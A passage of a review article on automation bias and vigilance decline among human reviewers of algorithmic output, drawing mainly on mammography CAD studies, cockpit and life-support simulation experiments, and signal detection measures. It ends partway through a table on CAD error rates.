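# Automation bias and vigilance decline in people who review algorithmic output

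## Human reviewers, their aids and their errors

Automation bias is the tendency of people to follow an automated aid in place of their own search and judgement. A vigilance decrement is a decline in people's detection of rare signals as they spend longer on a task. Both can affect reviewers, who check an algorithm's output or decide with its help, and who can overrule it. Reviewers include radiologists who read X-rays with software and programmers who approve code written by an AI agent. Breast cancer screening is a useful place to start because the reviewer's decision is yes or no and later tests settle most cases.

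### A reader and a batch of mammograms

In the English screening programme, a specialist called a reader reviews mammograms in batches of about 40 women, with two X-ray images of each breast. The reader decides whether to recall each woman for further tests or leave her until the next routine screen. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, put the time for a batch at 20 to 30 minutes, or 30 to 45 seconds a woman. Their trial covered 37,688 batches and about 10,500 detected cancers, so most batches contained no cancer that anyone found.

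Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious places on medical images. It has been on the market for mammography since 1998, and its marks are called prompts. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) describes a procedure used at two British centres. The reader first looked at the mammograms unaided and noted any abnormality, then called up the prompts, went back to the marked places and decided on a recommendation. The software put at least one prompt on 64% of the mammograms from women without cancer. At that rate, a reader with a batch of 40 would have to look at and dismiss prompts on the mammograms of about 25 healthy women.

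Readers dismissed most of the software's prompts on normal mammograms. They marked 7% of the prompted normal mammograms for recall, compared with 2% of the unprompted ones. This difference does not prove that the prompts caused the extra recalls, since the software and the readers may well find the same features suspicious.

### How screening works

Cancer is rare among the women who attend screening. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report 8.6 detected cancers per 1,000 women at each three-yearly screen in the United Kingdom and 4.2 per 1,000 at each yearly screen in the United States. False alarms are far more common. In each round, 33 per 1,000 British women and 93 per 1,000 American women have a recall that turns out to be unnecessary.

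Missed cancers are harder to count, because women whose screens are read as negative get no further tests. Some appear as interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next round. The rates are 2.9 per 1,000 women screened in the United Kingdom and 0.9 per 1,000 in the United States, where the interval is much shorter. If every interval cancer were a reader's miss, British screening would be finding about 75% of the cancers present (8.6 out of 11.5 per 1,000). Interval cancers are often the best available record of error, but an imperfect one, because some grew after the screen and no reader could have seen them, while other missed cancers stay hidden until the next round.

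In single reading, one person makes the decision, while in double reading two readers judge each case and disagreements go to a third reader for arbitration or to a group that seeks consensus. Double reading is standard in the United Kingdom. In the English trial, the two readers disagreed about roughly 3.5% of the women. Their judgements were not always independent, because only 16 of the 46 centres had systems that hid the first reader's decision from the second.

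### What the aid does and what is left to the person

CAD of this older kind only marks features. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues stress in *Computer Aided Detection* that its designers did not intend it as a diagnostic tool, so the reader still has to classify each marked feature and decide whether to recall the woman. They also describe readers who took a missing prompt as evidence against recall, which shows that readers do not always use CAD as its designers intended.

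Other aids give a verdict on the whole case. A face-matching program, for instance, may state whether two photographs show the same person, and the reviewer then agrees or disagrees. Because the reviewer starts with a complete answer, searching the images again can seem redundant.

An aid may also do the entire job and submit the result for approval, as a coding agent does when it proposes a change to a program. The reviewer then has to reconstruct enough of the work to notice any errors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, cite a randomised experiment on a smaller task of this kind, in which 2,784 people reviewed annotations suggested by an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

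A miss therefore means something different in each arrangement. A reader who overlooks an unmarked tumour has failed at a search that was always the reader's own job, whereas someone who approves a faulty program may never have searched it for faults.

### Errors that come from the aid

The term automation bias goes back to work by Mosier and colleagues in the 1990s on pilots in simulated flight. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes their definition, which describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow the aid's advice when it is wrong. In mammography, a reader commits an omission error by passing a woman because the software left her tumour unmarked,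 and a commission error by recalling a healthy woman because of a false prompt.

An omission error is a miss that occurs because the software gave no prompt. A reader may miss an unprompted cancer that the same reader would have missed without any software, so researchers need an unaided baseline to count these errors. Alberdi and colleagues had one group of readers judge a set of mammograms with CAD and a second, comparable group judge the same set without it. Of the cancers that the software had not prompted, readers with CAD recalled 33% and readers without it recalled 54%. The aided readers therefore missed 67% and the unaided readers 46%, so only the difference of 21 percentage points might reflect omission errors. Even that figure assumes that the two groups were equally skilled.

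The same pattern appears outside radiology. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns about unsafe prescriptions. Compared with working without alerts, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect behaviour by the software raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn, participants missed 28.7% more of the errors than people who had no alerts. An aid can therefore improve results on average while making its users perform worse in the cases where it fails.

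Complacency is a related idea, but it concerns how much reviewers check rather than the outcome. Reviewers are complacent if they check an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. They may still go a long time without making a mistake if the system happens to be right. Light checking is not necessarily complacent when the system is very reliable and little is at stake. Alberdi and colleagues cite the psychologist Neville Moray's objection that calling operators complacent blames them when the fault often lies in the design of the tool.

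### Two effects with separate evidence

Over-reliance can develop without a long shift. In the experiment behind *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 26 people each met a guide robot and, a few minutes later, faced a simulated fire with artificial smoke and alarms. All 26 followed the robot, although half of them had just watched it perform poorly as a guide. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* adds that the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building and away from a nearby doorway with exit signs. It is debatable how unreasonable it was to follow a machine with a lit emergency sign, but fatigue from long monitoring cannot explain it, because the participants had met the robot only minutes earlier.

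Research on the vigilance decrement began with people who had no software to advise them. In 1943 the British Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. He built a laboratory task in which people watched a pointer step round a dial and reported when it occasionally took a double step. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that even highly motivated people could not sustain their attention over sessions of more than two hours without making mistakes.

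Mackworth's result may not apply to screening. The classic curves that *The vigilance decrement* reproduces come from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. At the English detection rate and reading speed, a mammogram reader meets about one detectable cancer an hour. There is separate evidence on whether readers' performance declines over a session.

Automation bias and vigilance decline can each lead a reviewer to miss a tumour, and a single miss does not show which was responsible. Researchers measure automation bias by comparing reviewers with and without the aid at the same point in a session. They measure vigilance decline by comparing early and late cases, with the aid either present or absent throughout. If a study introduces the software and lengthens the session at the same time, researchers cannot measure either effect separately.

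### Measuring a reader's accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of targets that a reviewer detects. Specificity is the share of target-free cases that the reviewer passes. Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening and 80 of them have cancer, a prevalence of 0.8%, and the reviewer has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Recalled | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | about 70 | about 10 | 80 |
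| Women without cancer | about 496 | about 9,424 | 9,920 |
| Total | about 566 | about 9,434 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who have cancer, is 70 out of 566 here, or about 12%. Because healthy women are so numerous, a reader who is right about 95% of them is still wrong about seven recalls in eight. For comparison, about 21% of the women whom the English centres recalled in the trial, after two readings and arbitration, had cancer. Decisions not to recall are wrong far less often, since the reader has missed a cancer in roughly one passed woman in 1,000.

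Sensitivity and specificity both change when a reader becomes more or less willing to recall. A reader who recalled everyone would have a sensitivity of 100% without any skill. Signal detection theory separates skill from willingness to recall. It assumes that each case produces some level of suspicion in the reader, higher on average for women with cancer than for healthy women, though the two groups overlap. The reader recalls a woman when suspicion exceeds a threshold called the criterion.

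*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas. The hit rate is the same as sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is one minus specificity.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below its middle, so z(0.50) is 0. Only 5% of it lies more than 1.64 standard deviations below the middle, so z(0.05) is −1.64. For this reader z(0.88) is 1.17, and the results are:

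d′ = 1.17 − (−1.64) ≈ 2.82 (from unrounded values)

c = −½[1.17 + (−1.64)] ≈ 0.23

Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for cancers and the average for healthy women. A value of 0 means that the reader cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is measured from the point halfway between the two averages, and a positive value means that the reader asks for more evidence than that before recalling. It may seem odd to call a reader strict who recalls seven healthy women for each cancer, but c takes no account of how rare cancer is. (Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", which invites confusion with the screening term.)

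Both formulas assume that suspicion follows a normal curve in each group, with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal spread particularly doubtful, and yes-or-no decisions alone cannot test it. If the spreads differ, d′ can change just because the reader has become stricter.

### Why the distinction matters for remedies

Suppose the reader's sensitivity drops from 88% to 80%, so six more women go home with an undetected cancer. The drop could happen in two different ways.

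| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reader | 88% | 5.0% | 2.82 | 0.23 | 70 | 496 |
| Stricter criterion | 80% | 2.4% | 2.82 | 0.57 | 64 | 238 |
| Lower discriminability | 80% | 9.5% | 2.15 | 0.23 | 64 | 941 |

If the criterion has become stricter, the reader can still tell cancers from healthy tissue as well as before. Feedback about missed cancers, or an instruction to recall at a lower level of suspicion, could restore the original performance, but it would also lead to about 260 more false recalls of healthy women. Because of those extra recalls, it is not obvious that the change would be desirable.

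The same instruction would work poorly if discriminability had fallen. To get back to a hit rate of 88% with a d′ of 2.15, the reader would have to recall more than 1,600 healthy women. The reader's ability to see the difference has to improve, perhaps through rest, a clearer image or more training.

Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual reason is a change of criterion, meaning that inspectors become less willing to call an item faulty. Managers have adopted remedies based on this explanation that would fail if inspectors were instead losing discriminability, the ability to tell faulty items from good ones.

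Over-reliance can affect both discriminability (d′) and response bias. In the face-matching experiments of *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, wrong verdicts from the aid lowered participants' d′ and generally made them readier to answer "yes". On such cases, d′ can fall sharply even if people see the faces as clearly as before, because anyone who simply adopts a wrong verdict will say "target" where there is none and "no target" where there is one. Rest would do little for such a reviewer. Having people commit to their own answer before they see the aid's is more promising, and the same article cites preliminary evidence that this reduces over-reliance on wrong advice.

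## Why people check a reliable aid less

People miss a dependable aid's errors because they shift their attention to other tasks, rely on the aid's cue instead of searching fully, or look at evidence against the aid without taking it in. Most of the research took place in simulated cockpits and control rooms, where experimenters can make an aid fail at a chosen moment and record how each person responds.

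### Attention moves to other tasks

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and participants had to catch those themselves. Its detection rate was constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

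When participants also had to handle tracking and fuel management, those monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes than those monitoring one whose reliability changed. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently regardless of the routine's reliability, so they could evidently see the failures well enough when nothing else needed their attention.

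Time on the task cannot explain a gap that opens after 20 minutes, though it may look like a vigilance decrement, because both groups had worked equally long. It is less clear that high reliability caused the gap. The constant condition included a low level of reliability as well as a high one, so the result may have more to do with reliability staying the same than with it being high.

### The aid's cue replaces the search

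Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had a monitoring aid with people who had none. According to Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with a symbol for their aircraft, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft reached a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. These events occurred 100 times in total over eight trials, each a little more than eight minutes long.

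Half of the students had an automated aid that reported events and gave directives for responding to them. It failed to report six events and gave a wrong directive for six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always right.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
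| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka and colleagues' summary, that the unaided students out-performed the aided ones, is true of the events on which the aid failed but not of all 100 events together. The aided students gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 where the aid failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a warning about cockpit design, which is reasonable if the six new errors are much more dangerous than the 11 that the aid prevented. The scoring also slightly favours the unaided group, because any response to an unannounced event counted as noticing it, even pressing the wrong button, whereas the ordinary events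 required the right one. Comparing the two groups on the same six events is still fair.

Only one aided student resisted all six wrong directives, and 23% followed every one. On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%, so a belief that it was infallible does not explain why they followed it. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (a higher correlation). But they answered these questions after the task, so they may only have been describing what they had done.

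The aided students may have come to treat an announcement as the signal to look at the gauges, so they had no reason to look when the aid was silent. This explanation is more likely than a shift of attention from the gauges to the joystick, which should have improved their tracking. Their tracking did not measurably improve, and they rated the work as equally difficult.

Following a wrong directive is harder to explain, because the directive draws attention to the event. People might act on it without looking at the gauge, or they might look and decide to believe the computer. Skitka tried to separate these possibilities with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined themselves as pilots whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Each student made 18 choices, and the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied from choice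 to choice. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. People also showed no general preference for the computer in scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant, although in both they leaned towards whichever source told them to act.

Skitka concludes that people in the simulator had probably failed to check the gauges, since people who know both readings do not favour the computer. The written scenarios are evidence against a general preference for computers, but they tell readers explicitly that the readings conflict. Someone who glances at a gauge while doing two other tasks may see the same conflict without recognising it.

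### Looking without taking it in

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recorded what people checked. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, 42 of them received a diagnosis from an automated aid and 14 had to diagnose the fault themselves. To see a reading, a student had to click on a tank, flow meter or graph, which displayed it for 10 seconds. The researchers could therefore compare the readings each student opened with those needed to confirm the diagnosis.

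The experimenters warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check it. In the main session it diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 aided students accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 unaided students identified the same fault correctly. Yet 11 of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see the error. The students who caught it spent more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, whereas those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

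For a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted it:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower.
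- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid, accepted the diagnosis anyway and could not clearly say why.

Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had similar gaps in their recall. Manzey and colleagues compare the problem to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking directly at. The four students who accepted the diagnosis provide little evidence, and some of them may have read the flow correctly and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis. The unchanged pace of the students in the first experiment does support the comparison, though. It also means that a record that someone opened the evidence is weak proof that they verified the answer.

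In this task, unlike in Skitka's, people used the attention they saved for other work. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level once a minute, and those given the most automated aid became better at remembering to do so as soon as they had the aid. When the aids handled a fault properly, students who used them diagnosed it correctly about 100% of the time, compared with 91% for students who worked alone.

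### An account based on attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) argues that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on attention. A person who stops watching an automated monitor has withdrawn attention from the raw information, and so has a person who accepts an automated diagnosis without opening the readings. In this model, how much attention people still pay to that information depends on the person, the situation and the automation.

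Experience with the aid changes how much people check. Manzey and colleagues describe two feedback loops. Each time the aid is right, the person trusts it a little more and checks a little less. If no harm follows, perhaps only because the aid has not yet failed, the person learns that checking less was safe. A failure has the opposite effect, and the researchers expected one failure to outweigh many successes.

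Their second experiment supported part of this. Some students saw the aid fail at the start of the session, and their trust in it dropped sharply, then recovered only slowly over the correct diagnoses that followed. Their checking did not fall as their trust recovered, and they kept opening 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% among students who had seen no failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. But a longer run of successes had no clear effect. Six of 44 students accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and five of 44 did after 20. The numbers are small, but they don't support the idea that people become steadily more careless with each success.

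Parasuraman and Manzey associate complacency with having several tasks at once, which fits the 1993 finding that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. Competing tasks do not seem to be necessary for automation bias, however. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite cases of it in people with a single task, and suggest that it may occur because an aid's output is hard to verify. In their own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. The experts replaced initially correct estimates with wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts never repeated the task without the AI, so some of the reversals may be ordinary variation between two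 attempts.

The review reports both effects in experts as well as novices. Manzey and colleagues describe a study in which pilots facing simulated icing made worse decisions with wrong advice than with no advice, even though they could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that the advice was wrong. Expertise might still offer some protection, since Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. But Alberdi and colleagues cite an experiment with spelling and grammar software in which skilled writers' performance dropped more than weaker writers' when the software failed to flag a mistake, presumably because skilled writers would have caught more of those mistakes unaided.

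The strongest claim in the review is that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka tested this with 144 students, who performed the flight task alone or in pairs. A second crew member made no measurable difference, and neither did the word "Verify" on the screen beside each directive. Telling students that they must verify the directives did not help significantly either. Teaching them about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, did reduce commission errors. Students who had this training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after the usual training. But they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else, probably because there was no directive to make them question what was happening.

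### False alarms and ignored aids

People can also rely on an aid too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call this disuse and say false alarms often cause it. After enough false alarms, people respond slowly or stop responding, and they may then ignore a real alarm. Psychologists often call this the "cry wolf" effect.

Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare faults are. Suppose a fault is present in one case in 1,000, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also sounds in 2% of fault-free cases. In 100,000 cases there will be 99 real alarms and about 2,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 21 is real. A designer could make the alarm less sensitive, so that it detects 90% of faults and sounds in 0.2% of fault-free cases. Nearly one alarm in three would then be real, but the alarm would miss 10 faults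 instead of one. People who have come to treat silence as a sign that all is well may miss those faults too.

A designer who reduces false alarms may therefore increase omission errors. The trade-off matters for mammography software, whose prompts mostly fall on healthy tissue.

Visible errors by an aid can damage trust out of proportion to their number. Alberdi and colleagues cite experiments in which people at first trusted an aid regardless of its reliability, then lost trust sharply once they noticed its errors. Those who learned why the aid made its errors were more willing to trust it and follow its advice. However, an explanation that restores trust in a poor aid could replace disuse with over-reliance.

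People can over-rely on an aid even when they have little trust in it. The students in Skitka's first experiment thought the aid was considerably less reliable than it was, but they still followed most of its wrong directives.

### When a check is worth its cost

So far, less checking has looked like a failure, but checking costs time, and most checks of a good aid find nothing. A check is worth making when

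e × d × L > k

where e is the aid's error rate, d is the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L is the loss from an error that nobody catches, and k is the cost of the check. The left side is the average loss that one check prevents.

Suppose an aid is wrong in 2% of cases, and each check takes 30 seconds and has a 50% chance of catching an error if there is one. On average, one check in 100 finds an error, because 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The reviewer therefore spends 100 × 30 seconds, or 50 minutes, for each error found. Checking is worthwhile only if an uncaught error would cause more than 50 minutes of extra work or equivalent harm.

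| Error rate (e) | Chance of finding an error (d) | Time per check (k) | Checking pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 30 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 2% | 50% | 30 seconds | 50 minutes |
| 0.2% | 50% | 30 seconds | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 2% | 10% | 30 seconds | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 2% | 95% | 5 minutes | about 4 hours 20 minutes |

When the aid becomes 10 times more reliable, an error has to do 10 times as much harm before the same check is worthwhile. A sensible person would therefore check a more reliable aid less, even without any bias or lapse of attention. The fourth row shows the effect of an inattentive check. If the reviewer opens the evidence but barely takes it in, d falls and the 30-second check does very little good.

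The five-minute check in the last row finds 95% of errors. Compared with the 30-second check, it takes four and a half minutes longer and raises d by 45 percentage points. For a reviewer who could do either, the extra time is worthwhile only if a missed error would waste more than 8 hours 20 minutes.

The same arithmetic applies to alarms, with e replaced by the share of alarms that are real. Suppose one alarm in 20 is real, and the reviewer needs 30 seconds to investigate and has an even chance of finding a real fault. Investigating then saves time on average if missing the fault would waste more than 20 minutes. Ignoring such an alarm can therefore be reasonable when the fault is trivial, but it can be reckless when the fault is serious.

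Some evidence suggests that people check less when checking takes more effort. In the first life-support experiment, students opened 98% of the necessary readings when two were enough to confirm a diagnosis and 93% when they needed three or four. When they also had to intervene in the system and watch the result, they completed 91% of the necessary steps. Students with the most automated aid were the most likely to skip the interventions. Competing tasks also make checking more demanding, because looking at a gauge briefly takes attention away from something else. This may be why people in the 1993 experiment monitored so well when monitoring was all they had to do.

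The calculation changes when the reviewer spends time on the check but someone else suffers the loss. Suppose an uncaught error wastes 10 hours of a customer's time. With the figures from the second row, each 30-second check prevents an average loss of six minutes, so it is well worth making. But suppose only 5% of the loss falls on the reviewer, perhaps as a complaint or extra work. The reviewer then spends 30 seconds to save an average of 18, and has a reason to skip the check. With these figures, checking saves the reviewer time overall only if more than one twelfth of the loss, or 50 minutes out of 10 hours, falls on the reviewer. A reviewer under pressure to finish a quota has a higher k and even less reason to check.

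The inequality assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate, but people mostly learn that rate by checking, and a team that stops checking will not notice when an aid gets worse. An average rate can also hide a group of difficult cases in which the aid is often wrong and checking is well worth the time. The inequality also leaves out the chance that a reviewer who checks will overturn a correct answer, which reduces the benefit of checking.

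### Moray's objection

Neville Moray, the psychologist who objected to calling operators complacent, also argued that a missed failure does not prove complacency. A person who rarely checks a reliable system may be checking it as often as is worthwhile, and even the best schedule of checks will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers first have to work out the optimal amount of checking and then show that people checked less than that.

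In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) modelled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and penalised departures from it. When they applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but became more efficient as the session went on. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that this improvement is inconsistent with complacency as the explanation for the poor monitoring.

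That conclusion depends on which model of the best strategy is used. In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas the inequality above makes checking less worthwhile as reliability rises. The same operator could therefore count as complacent under one model but not the other.

Manzey and colleagues offer a partial reply. Before looking at the results, they worked out which readings a student needed to confirm each diagnosis. As the first experiment went on, students opened fewer of the readings that were merely useful but kept opening nearly all of the necessary ones. By this standard, most of the decline in checking was efficient, much as Moray would have predicted. But seven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment, and six of the 11 in the second, had checked too little, skipping at least one reading they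 needed.

Moray's objection does not apply to the students who opened everything but took in too little. They spent time on checks and got almost none of the benefit, which cannot be an efficient way to divide attention. They were not "complacent" in the sense of checking too little either, since they made the right number of checks.

Even the students' under-checking is hard to call irrational from their own point of view. They received €70 for completing the study, and accepting a wrong diagnosis would not harm a real crew, so they arguably checked more than the inequality justifies. These experiments show that people check less than a task requires even after a warning, but they don't show how much a reviewer would check if a mistake could harm a patient or end a career.

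## How prompts change a reader's decisions

Mammogram readers are professionals, unlike the students in those experiments. Researchers who give them old mammograms know which women had cancer and what the software marked. These studies show that prompts can change hundreds of individual decisions while leaving the average score almost unchanged.

### Four outcomes of marking an image

When a woman has cancer, the software may mark the cancer, mark only other parts of her mammogram, or mark nothing. When she does not have cancer, any mark is false. Marks can affect the reader's search by drawing the eye to some places and away from others. They can also affect the decision by making a feature the reader has already noticed seem more or less suspicious.

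*Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) reports laboratory experiments that produced all four outcomes. In one experiment, 24 volunteers looked for one kind of cancerous mass, which the researchers had pasted into 2% of a long series of normal mammograms. The prompt was a red box. Of the 100 images with a cancer, 60 had the box around the cancer, 20 had it somewhere else and 20 had no box. In a later experiment, people searched for a range of masses, some of them benign, which is closer to a reader's real job. The table gives the share of cancers that people missed when cancers were rare. The last row comes from separate experiments without boxes.

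| | One kind of cancer | Range of masses |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Box somewhere else | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| No box on this image | 25.8% | 16.3% |
| Experiment without boxes | 10.2% | 20.0% |

A correct box helped in both experiments. People looking for one kind of cancer did worst when the box was missing, but people looking for a range of masses did worst when it was in the wrong place. When the box was missing, the second group did slightly better than people who never had boxes. People with boxes were also much readier to report a mass. In the experiment without boxes, people gave a false alarm on 13.1% of the images that had no mass. In the experiment with boxes, they did so on 47.0% of such images when a false box was present and on 32.2% when there was no box.

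Different people took part in the experiments with and without boxes, so some of these gaps may have nothing to do with the boxes. Even so, the second column would be misleading without the unaided figure. The 16.3% miss rate without a box looks like harm when compared with 3.0% with a correct box, but it is lower than the 20.0% that people missed unaided.

The same problem affects figures from real readers. Gilbert and colleagues found that readers using CAD recalled 82% of the women whose cancer the software had correctly marked, but only 15% of those whose cancer it had not. But their sample included cancers diagnosed years after the mammogram, many of which may have been barely visible at the time. The software marked 94% of the cancers found at the original screening and 17% of those found later. Readers would probably have recalled far more of the first group than of the second even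 without the software.

### Where readers look

*Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng et al., 2001) varied the quality of the computer's marks on the same images. Seven radiologists read 120 cases containing 57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium). They read the cases once without marks and four times with them. The marks covered either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities, with either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image.

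The radiologists performed better with the most accurate marks than they did unaided. As the marks became less accurate, the radiologists' accuracy also fell, and they missed more abnormalities in the unmarked areas. Extra false marks mainly reduced detection of masses, while missing marks mainly reduced detection of microcalcifications.

In *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002), one radiologist ignored every marked region and reported only abnormalities found elsewhere. This reader found between 43% and 60% of the unmarked abnormalities, compared with 76% of all abnormalities when the screen showed no marks. The unmarked abnormalities may have been harder to see, which would explain part of the gap. However, the reader also found fewer of them when the number of false marks rose from 0.5 to 2 per image. False marks do not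 change how visible abnormalities are elsewhere in the image, so they probably took up attention that the reader needed to find them. This result comes from a single radiologist, and it would be good to repeat it with others.

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe used eye tracking in 2012 to study the interference in people searching for a letter T among Ls. Kunar and colleagues report that these people also missed unmarked targets more often than marked ones. Researchers have studied real scans less. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes an eye-tracking study of people reading CT scans of the colon, in which marks drew their eyes to polyps sooner but also made them spend longer on each scan. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* points out that few researchers have measured how marks affect visual search. Much more is known about how marks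 affect decisions.

### How readily readers recall

False marks can make a reader more willing to recall women in general. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a test in which 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom later had an interval cancer. The software marked the site of the cancer in 16 of those 31 but also marked 82% of the mammograms from women without cancer.

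| | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers identified | 32.2% | 42.1% |
| Women without cancer recalled | 16.9% | 23.9% |
| Discriminability (d′) | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.71 | 0.45 |

The first two rows come from the test, and the last two follow from them if we treat the 19 radiologists as a single reader. The value of d′ hardly changed, so the radiologists were about as poor at telling the two groups apart as before. The extra 10 points of sensitivity may still be worth having, but an instruction to recall more women might have achieved much the same result without software.

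Readers may also give more weight to a mark that indicates higher confidence. The software that Gilbert and colleagues tested drew larger marks where it calculated a higher chance of cancer. Among healthy women whose only marks were for calcifications, readers recalled five of the 11 with a large mark and two of the 72 with small ones. As with the readers' other responses to marks in that sample, the marks did not necessarily cause these recalls.

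According to Patient Care Online, radiologists in a study of 341 mammograms were less likely to recommend further tests for a visible lesion when software had left it unmarked than when they worked without the software. Stephen Taplin, who led the study, suggested that they may have been deferring to the software's interpretation over their own.

A reader can sometimes reasonably treat a blank mammogram, one with no marks, as evidence against cancer. In Gilbert and colleagues' sample, 36% of the healthy women had blank mammograms, compared with at most 6% of the women whose cancer the original screening had found. A blank mammogram was therefore at least six times as common among the healthy women. If 0.8% of the women who attend screening have a cancer of this kind, a woman with a blank mammogram has a less than 0.14% chance of having one.

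Readers do not know how much the absence of prompts on a mammogram should lower their suspicion of cancer. The right amount depends on how often the software misses cancers, and a reader who sees one cancer an hour has little chance to find out. The absence of prompts is also weaker evidence against cancer when the reader has already noticed something faint, because the software tends to miss faint cancers.

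### A British trial with no average effect

The most detailed evidence on these effects comes from a trial that Taylor and colleagues ran for the UK's Health Technology Assessment programme. Fifty readers, 30 of them radiologists, judged mammograms from 180 women. They read each set of mammograms twice, once with CAD and once without, in random order and at least a week apart. Sixty of the women had cancer. Screening had found 40 of these cancers, and the other 20 were interval cancers that a panel of radiologists could see on the earlier mammogram.

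On average, the software made almost no difference. Sensitivity was 75.3% without it and 75.8% with it, and specificity was about 82% either way. Readers may have seen so many false marks that they ignored all of them.

*Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) tested this explanation by grouping the cases by what the software had done.

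| Type of error | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer that the software marked | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Missed a cancer that the software did not mark | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| Recalled a healthy woman with no marks | 15.5% | 9.7% |
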